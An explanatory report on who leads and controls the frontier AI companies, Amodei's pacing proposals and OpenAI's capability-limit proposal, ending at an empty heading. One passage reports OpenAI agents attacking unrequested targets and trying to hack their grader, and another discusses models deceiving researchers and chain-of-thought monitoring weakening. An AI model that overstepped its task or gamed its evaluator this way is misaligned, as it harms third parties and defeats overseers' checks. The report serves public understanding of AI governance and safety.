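# How the heads of frontier AI companies differ, and the governance conflicts inside those companies

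## Who runs the frontier AI companies, and who can remove them

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Five US companies fit that description in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Several of their heads have said publicly that the systems they build could become catastrophically dangerous. They disagree about how to respond, and some of the companies have had open fights over who is in charge.

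### The people

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He founded it in 2015 with Elon Musk, several others and Greg Brockman, who is now its president. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, directs its research.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a group of colleagues. The following year, he and six co-founders started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He runs the company with his sister Daniela, who is president and chair of the board.

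Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and in 2023 founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) lists Musk's rocket company SpaceX as xAI's owner. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and now leads Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now Meta, and still runs it. In 2025 he brought in Alexandr Wang, who had built the data-labelling company Scale AI, to lead Meta's work on advanced AI.

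Three of the five companies trace back to the same small group at OpenAI. People who now argue in public about the future of AI once shared an office, and Musk and some of his former colleagues have ended up in court against each other. It is often hard to tell whether a dispute between them comes from a difference of opinion or an old grudge.

### The words they argue in

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it on examples and rewards, and a model can do well in training while having learned a different aim that earned the same reward. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An alignment error that makes a chatbot give somebody a bad answer might be impossible to correct in a superintelligence.

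Recursive self-improvement is AI building its own successors, and people call it "full" when no human takes part. The worry is that if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, people will have less and less time to notice that something has gone wrong. The attraction for companies is commercial. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public and concluded that this kind of self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

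Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argued for it in an essay in September 2026 and Altman did so in an interview the same weekend, as Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. She also noted that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry moving together. Amodei sounded firmer on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he said in a message printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and he promised to take as long as necessary. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as committing Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company. Amodei's promise may be consistent with that reading if he meant that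 Anthropic will hold back a particular model until it is confident in it, and not that it will slow down while others speed up, but his wording allows either meaning.

### Boards, nonprofit parents and founders' votes

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, a small group that approves the largest decisions, hires the chief executive and can dismiss one it has lost confidence in. Who can remove a company's head therefore depends on who sits on the board and who put them there.

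A nonprofit appoints every director of OpenAI's business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A nonprofit has no owners and must use its assets for a stated purpose, but it may control a business that does have owners. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's power over the board comes from special rights, not from the size of its stake. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

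Sources disagree about whether the Foundation alone can remove directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the attorney general of Delaware, who negotiated the terms, as saying that only the nonprofit may appoint and remove them. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that has followed the restructuring closely, says the right to appoint is exclusive but the right to remove is shared. It is also unclear whether the Foundation and the business are separate in practice. Transformer noted that the two boards were almost identical when the new structure began, and that their members largely deferred to Altman, who sits on the Foundation's board. The main exception to the overlap is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board.

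A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one too. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed with the US securities regulator, lists what the company's directors have to balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its own purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Few listed companies are PBCs. Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, names the spectacles brand Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among them, and all are far smaller than Anthropic. PBC status widens what directors may consider but gives the public no say in choosing them.

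Founders can keep voting control of a company by holding shares that carry extra votes. A company can issue two classes of stock, one with a single vote per share for the public and one with, say, ten votes per share for insiders. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and all 10 carry ten votes, the founder casts 100 votes and everyone else casts 90, so 10% of the ownership brings about 53% of the votes. Whoever has a majority can elect the directors, and directors seldom dismiss the person who can replace them. Zuckerberg has long controlled Meta this way.

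Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger. The company told investors that only holders of its ten-vote Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls those shares (Wang and Binnie, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, 2026). The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon, since the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive, even in companies with a controlling founder. Musk was to hold more than 82% of the votes once SpaceX listed in June 2026, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

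Anthropic's seven founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company that the founders set up together holds this share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei cannot use it alone. Their personal holdings are also close to equal, at about 241 million to 245 million shares each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, though safeguards limit its freedom over one of those seats. The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and can only change the directors who could.

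In early December 2026 the five companies stood as follows.

| Company | Head | Legal form | Who can remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation; not listed | The board of OpenAI Group, whose directors the Foundation appoints and can replace |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | The board: the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors and shareholders elect three, with the founders casting 50.1% of the shareholders' votes |
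| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the laboratory | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary listed corporation | Google's and Alphabet's management; Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of the votes over its board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chairman | Ordinary listed corporation with two classes of voting shares | Formally the board, but Zuckerberg's own votes decide who sits on it |
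| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive of its owner | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation listed since June 2026 | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, which in effect means Musk |

Of the five, only Hassabis has superiors who can dismiss him as an ordinary management decision. His views on pace or safety become Google's policy only if they agree. The other four answer to a board, except Musk, who answers to almost nobody.

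### Why the power of removal matters

In most industries a poor chief executive loses the shareholders' money, and the shareholders' representatives can intervene. AI companies say the stakes of their product are higher. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* summarises Anthropic as warning that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. If that is even roughly right, a mistake would mostly harm people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk. Many of the safeguards against such a mistake are voluntary. A company delays a release or halts a training run because its head decided to, and the decision lasts only as long as the head, or whoever can replace the head, supports it.

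A serious argument against making the heads easy to remove is that investors may want to get rid of a chief executive for being too careful. Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities, lowering the shares' value in the near term. A board elected by ordinary shareholders might not tolerate that for long, and the founders' votes and the Trust exist partly to prevent such a board from intervening.

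But the same voting control also protects a careless head. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted for years when activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Zuckerberg's votes let him ignore the shareholders. Voting control protects a founder's judgement, good or bad, so it makes a company safer only if the founder is right about the danger and stays right as the financial stakes grow.

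A board can also have the formal power to remove its chief executive but fail to make the removal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

### Four explanations for a conflict

Open conflict at one of these companies may be caused by disagreement about AI, distrust of a person, money, or the legal structure. The people involved are unreliable sources on the cause, since each has a reason to prefer one explanation. Critics who leave tend to say they left over safety, while companies tend to say the issue was personal conduct.

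OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, while the company cited a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full, OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the dismissals. It agreed with their call for an industry-wide commitment to monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. But it said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and it declined to say how. These facts are consistent with a quarrel about safety, a loss of trust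 or commercial pressure, and an outsider needs other evidence to choose between these explanations.

If disagreement about AI caused a split, written records from before the split should show a dispute over a specific decision, such as a release, a training run or a law. People should also stick to their views when doing so means losing money or position. Founders who say they left over safety weaken that claim if they then run their new company much as they ran the old one.

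When a conflict comes from distrust, people complain that someone withheld information or broke a promise. People who agree about AI take opposite sides, and the conflict eases once a particular person leaves, even though the company's policy hasn't changed. Distrust and disagreement over policy will often occur together. A researcher may resign because she doesn't believe the chief executive's promises about safety, and then the best one can do is ask whether she first doubted the plan or the chief executive.

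Fights that cluster around funding rounds, share sales and changes of ownership suggest that money is a motive, as do opinions that change with people's stakes. Financial motives include more than personal greed. Anthropic's founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, but they have pledged to give away 80% of them, so a wish to be rich explains less there than it might elsewhere. The company has also made computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, according to The Korea Times, and it has to earn that money whatever its founders want for themselves.

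Legal structure is a different kind of cause because it doesn't start disputes, but it determines which ones can become struggles for control and who wins them. Umoh borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" and "exit", the choice between staying to change an institution that seems to be going astray and leaving it. One would expect dissenters to resign from a company like SpaceX, where voice has little force because no one can outvote the head, and some disputes to end in a vote at companies whose directors hold real power over the head. If companies with very different rules break apart in the same way, the rules explain little.

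## Dario Amodei: stay at the frontier and slow it by law

Dario Amodei wants Anthropic to keep building some of the world's most capable AI, and he wants a law to stop Anthropic and its rivals from building it too fast. Critics think these goals contradict each other, but Amodei explained in two essays in the autumn of 2026 why he thinks they belong together.

### The case for taking part

Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up the search for medical treatments. He soon began working on its risks too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and that people were wrong to treat it as fixed. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards around the model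 and how well its developers tested them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developers trained it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Amodei thinks a careful company can make the world safer by developing frontier AI if other companies copy its practices. He calls this copying a "Race to the Top", and his main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

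The recruitment story relies on Amodei's own account, but there are public examples of rivals following Anthropic. Other leading companies wrote their own safety frameworks after Anthropic published one in 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

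Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, it also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's rivals then copy its speed as well as its caution, which is harmful on balance if even the most cautious company is not cautious enough. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This concession weakens Amodei's case for trying to lead, though it still leaves him a reason to take part in building AI.

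Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China does not join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how the company would find out if it couldn't. This omission is serious because a promise to stop means little unless somebody has decided in advance what would trigger it.

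### The plan of September 2026

Amodei opposed slowing AI development when others proposed it in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. He believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally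 misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would embed outside evaluators, with access much like an employee's, who could check whether it was keeping its promises. The companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei also took a hard line on China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his support for restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

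Since Anthropic could carry out only the first step alone, Amodei hoped that companies would agree on standards voluntarily while legislators caught up.

### Five principles for a law

By 30 November, when he published the second essay, Amodei had moved from asking companies to cooperate to proposing that governments compel them. Diario TI gives a full account of the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

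1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would have to report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies with a licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
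3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, on the model of the supervisors who work inside banks.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no figures for the thresholds.

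The attention to internal use is important because a company can run a model for months before releasing it, and the model may be helping to design its successor during that time. A law that applied only to products would not cover this period.

Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that US states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that the first three principles would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but gave regulators little information, and he says Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's AI law and another for its own purposes. He adds that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

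### How a waiting period would slow the loop

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement more directly than the other four principles do. When a company's researchers, working with model A, finish training a better one, model B, they normally put B to work at once. B writes code and runs experiments for model C, so C arrives sooner than it would have with only A's help. C then does the same for model D, and if each model is a better researcher than the last, the gaps between generations shrink.

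Under Amodei's rule, B could do safety and security work during the wait but no research on making C more capable, which would continue with A. Human researchers would have two or three months to study B before it influenced its successor. If they found during that time that B had learned to deceive them, B would not yet have helped to build C.

The rule also limits how fast the loop can run. With a 60-day wait, there could be at most about six generations a year, each helping to build the next, even if AI cut the rest of the work to almost nothing. With 90 days the limit would be about four, and with 14 days about 26. The wait therefore matters fairly little while each generation takes many months, but a great deal if the loop speeds up. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

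The waiting period would not delay superintelligence by much, according to Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They added the rule to a model of AI progress made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold. On this estimate, the rule would provide a fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September he wanted. The estimate depends on a single forecasting model and leaves out the capability thresholds and any extension by an agency, either of which could hold an AI model back for longer. Still, the waiting period is the only one of Amodei's measures for slowing AI whose effect has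 been estimated in numbers.

Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. Nineteen days before Amodei's essay, a researcher posting as annawang (2026) described how a similar one could work, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The company would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted to use, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version without revealing it, and the waiting period would start that day. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use a checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

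In this version, the developer could keep training while it waited. Annawang considered blocking training too but decided against it, because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump once training resumed.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

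Mynavi News (2026) adds that smaller-scale research and development continued inside Anthropic during the delay. The company has put off the expensive training run, but its researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in it, so a better model may partly make up for the lost six weeks.

Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable in the first 14 days after training it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its engineers found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

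Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also concedes that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he was nearly speechless at how little this was. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After the second essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. If superintelligence were six generations of Claude away, which Häggström considers optimistic, a 14-day pause for each would add only 12 weeks.

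Outsiders also have trouble checking that Anthropic did what it says. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which may use a new model at once, and what counts as capability research, which may not. Tech Trenches still believes the company did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble.

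### The pledge that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic once made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023: if tests showed that a model was too risky for the safeguards in place, the company would hold it back until they improved. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

Anthropic loosened the policy as its models reached higher levels. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete found that the full definition of level 4 was still missing. A spokesperson said that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that it did have capability thresholds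 for level 4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, which the newer policy lacked.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The condition about a lead makes sense if a company that stops alone just loses its place to competitors who may be less careful. Amodei reasoned in much the same way in September, when he recommended a coordinated slowdown because it would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage.

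By November, Amodei was asking governments to impose on every frontier company something close to the rule that Anthropic had stopped imposing on itself. This is consistent if a pause by one company achieves nothing, and he says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The autumn delay is harder to reconcile with that view, because Anthropic slowed down alone in what Amodei describes as a close race, and was more cautious than the February change required. But Anthropic withdrew a firm pledge after less than three years, and it can withdraw an experiment more easily.

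The policy still sets thresholds, and Anthropic may have crossed an important one. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research appeared to have already been passed. Mowshowitz reprinted her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra was giving her own reading of her colleagues' findings, and Anthropic had not yet published its assessment.

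### Would the rules protect the incumbents?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, and the suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules too expensive for newcomers to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported a similar complaint about the second essay from the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam. He added that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI but none on how to align the officials who could switch it off.

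Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his colleagues sincerely believe what they say about the danger. That answers the charge of bad faith, but sincere people can still write rules that suit them. A better reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier companies, and so to Anthropic from the first day. According to Lawfare, earlier AI bills tried to spare small firms by covering only companies with revenue of $500 million or more, though start-ups dispute that this frees them from the cost. A start-up that caught up with the leaders would face the full burden just as it began to threaten them. But if the danger lies in what a model can do, exempting newcomers with equally capable models would defeat the purpose of the rules.

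Sacks has also said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei points to aviation and medicines.

Other critics say that Anthropic wants too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that works on AI law, said that the company's lobbyists aim for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive writes. Diario TI reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which came to light in October, would have overridden state laws, but a month later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further. If the draft reflected Anthropic's aims, it supports the charge of self-interest better than anything in the essays, because a single lenient federal law would benefit a large company.

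### Warning and accelerating at once

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number was also very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

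Amodei published his first call for a slowdown in the middle of that period. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already told Scientific American that an earlier call from Anthropic was not genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira objects instead that if a company so worried about AI builds it anyway, everyone else will feel free to do so.

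METR's findings show that Anthropic is helping to cause the problem Amodei describes, but they do not show that he was insincere. The acceleration is the first reason he gives for slowing down, and METR finished its work a month before he announced the new measures. His defence has to be that the other companies would carry on without Anthropic. Google's release of four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November gives that some support. A second assessment in 2027 would be a fairer test of whether Anthropic has slowed down, provided that outsiders could follow it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

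Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This reason is plausible, but McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic would also have a commercial motive for keeping the same facts secret.

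### The timing of the announcement

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering at $83 a share that raised $81 billion. They dipped below that price the week before Amodei published the second essay on 30 November. On the day he published it, they closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. To a cynic, this looks like a company trying to raise its share price by advertising its virtue and power.

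The rise is weak evidence for that. Tech Trenches, though hostile to Anthropic, notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index-tracking funds to buy it. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus before buying any shares. The prospectus described the delay as a business risk, while the essay presented it as leadership on safety.

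Investors may also have responded to Amodei's statement in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude was speeding up the work. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, Mynavi News reported.

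## Sam Altman and Greg Brockman: keep building within agreed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to keep building smarter models, but to agree on how far ahead of people those models may get. They set out this position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman had spent much of the previous four years arguing for speed. He wrote on X that limits were "not a natural position for me", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

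### How Altman came to favour limits

In early 2023 Altman thought people would adapt to AI best if they met it in stages. OpenAI would release each model, watch how people used and misused it, and fix the problems while models were still too weak to do great damage. He also thought it safer to start early and build fast, because if developers waited until computing power was cheap and plentiful, somebody could use it all at once and make a sudden jump that nobody was ready for.

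Altman didn't want to leave everything to the companies. In May 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. They also expected the world to need an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect and restrict the most advanced projects.

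Altman was vaguer about the technical problem. After the safety researcher Jan Leike left and criticised OpenAI in May 2024, Altman and Brockman promised to raise their safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). That December, an interviewer at the New York Times' DealBook Summit asked Altman whether anyone would figure out how to avoid the dangers of superintelligence. He said he had faith in researchers and assumed they would. Morrow (2024), in *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not*, objected that this assumed a lot, especially since he was also relying on governments to coordinate.

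In 2026 Altman talked more about who would hold power. In June, TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* (2026) reported that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had rejected a future in which AI automates everything. In August he told a podcaster that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

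Altman went further in an October interview with Politico. He said the world must accept some bad consequences of AI in exchange for its benefits and for people's freedom to decide for themselves. According to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of the interview, he also rejected the idea of one San Francisco laboratory controlling the technology and handing out its benefits to avoid the risks. He made this point while describing his differences with Anthropic.

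A month later he was calling for limits. The two positions are compatible if Altman will tolerate some harm from people using AI, because he expects them to do far more good with it, but won't tolerate humans losing control of it. In early November he wrote that keeping people in control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He had already told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

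### The two principles

The November statement's first principle is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman think the limits would be necessary even if researchers solved alignment, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

A minister might have a perfectly loyal adviser who is far cleverer than she is. She can reject the adviser's proposals, but she cannot follow the reasoning behind them, and they keep turning out well, so after a while she approves them all. She is still formally in charge, but the adviser now makes the decisions, despite never having been disloyal.

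Under the second principle, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. The main test at the first threshold would be monitorability.

Researchers now monitor models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a problem. Brockman warned in November that this method may become less useful because more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A company that reached the first threshold might therefore need a new way to monitor its model.

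Altman argues for common standards on the grounds that AI companies can't see what their rivals are doing. A shared limit would stop every company at the same point. When an interviewer at the 2026 DealBook Summit, on 18 November, asked him whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called a race in those conditions a bad thing, TheWrap reported.

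In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. He and Brockman did propose a way to measure progress towards a limit, one that Pachocki had explained eight days earlier.

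### Perplexity as a yardstick

A language model learns during pretraining to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that the developers kept out of its training data.

Suppose the test text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the probability the model typically gave the correct token. The perplexity is the inverse of 1/4, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

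OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, a perplexity of 4 becomes about 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 becomes about 0.69. Pachocki gave the following scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The third column converts them, also assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
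|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Transformative abilities that he cannot predict |

The test text is OpenAI's own internal code. Pachocki chose it because the company relies on these figures most when it tracks its pretraining.

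He gives several reasons for using perplexity to set limits. Ordinary benchmarks eventually stop being useful because models solve nearly all the problems in them, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. New abilities also tend to appear as perplexity falls, and nobody knows beforehand which abilities will appear at which score. A company that tests only for known dangers could miss a new one, but it would still see perplexity falling.

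Pachocki's most urgent reason is that AI may soon start improving pretraining itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when the model that scored about 0.76 suddenly began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. His colleague Boaz Barak describes the resulting loop, in which clever ideas lower the score, a lower score means a better model, and better models produce more of those ideas. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

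He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Weaknesses of the measure

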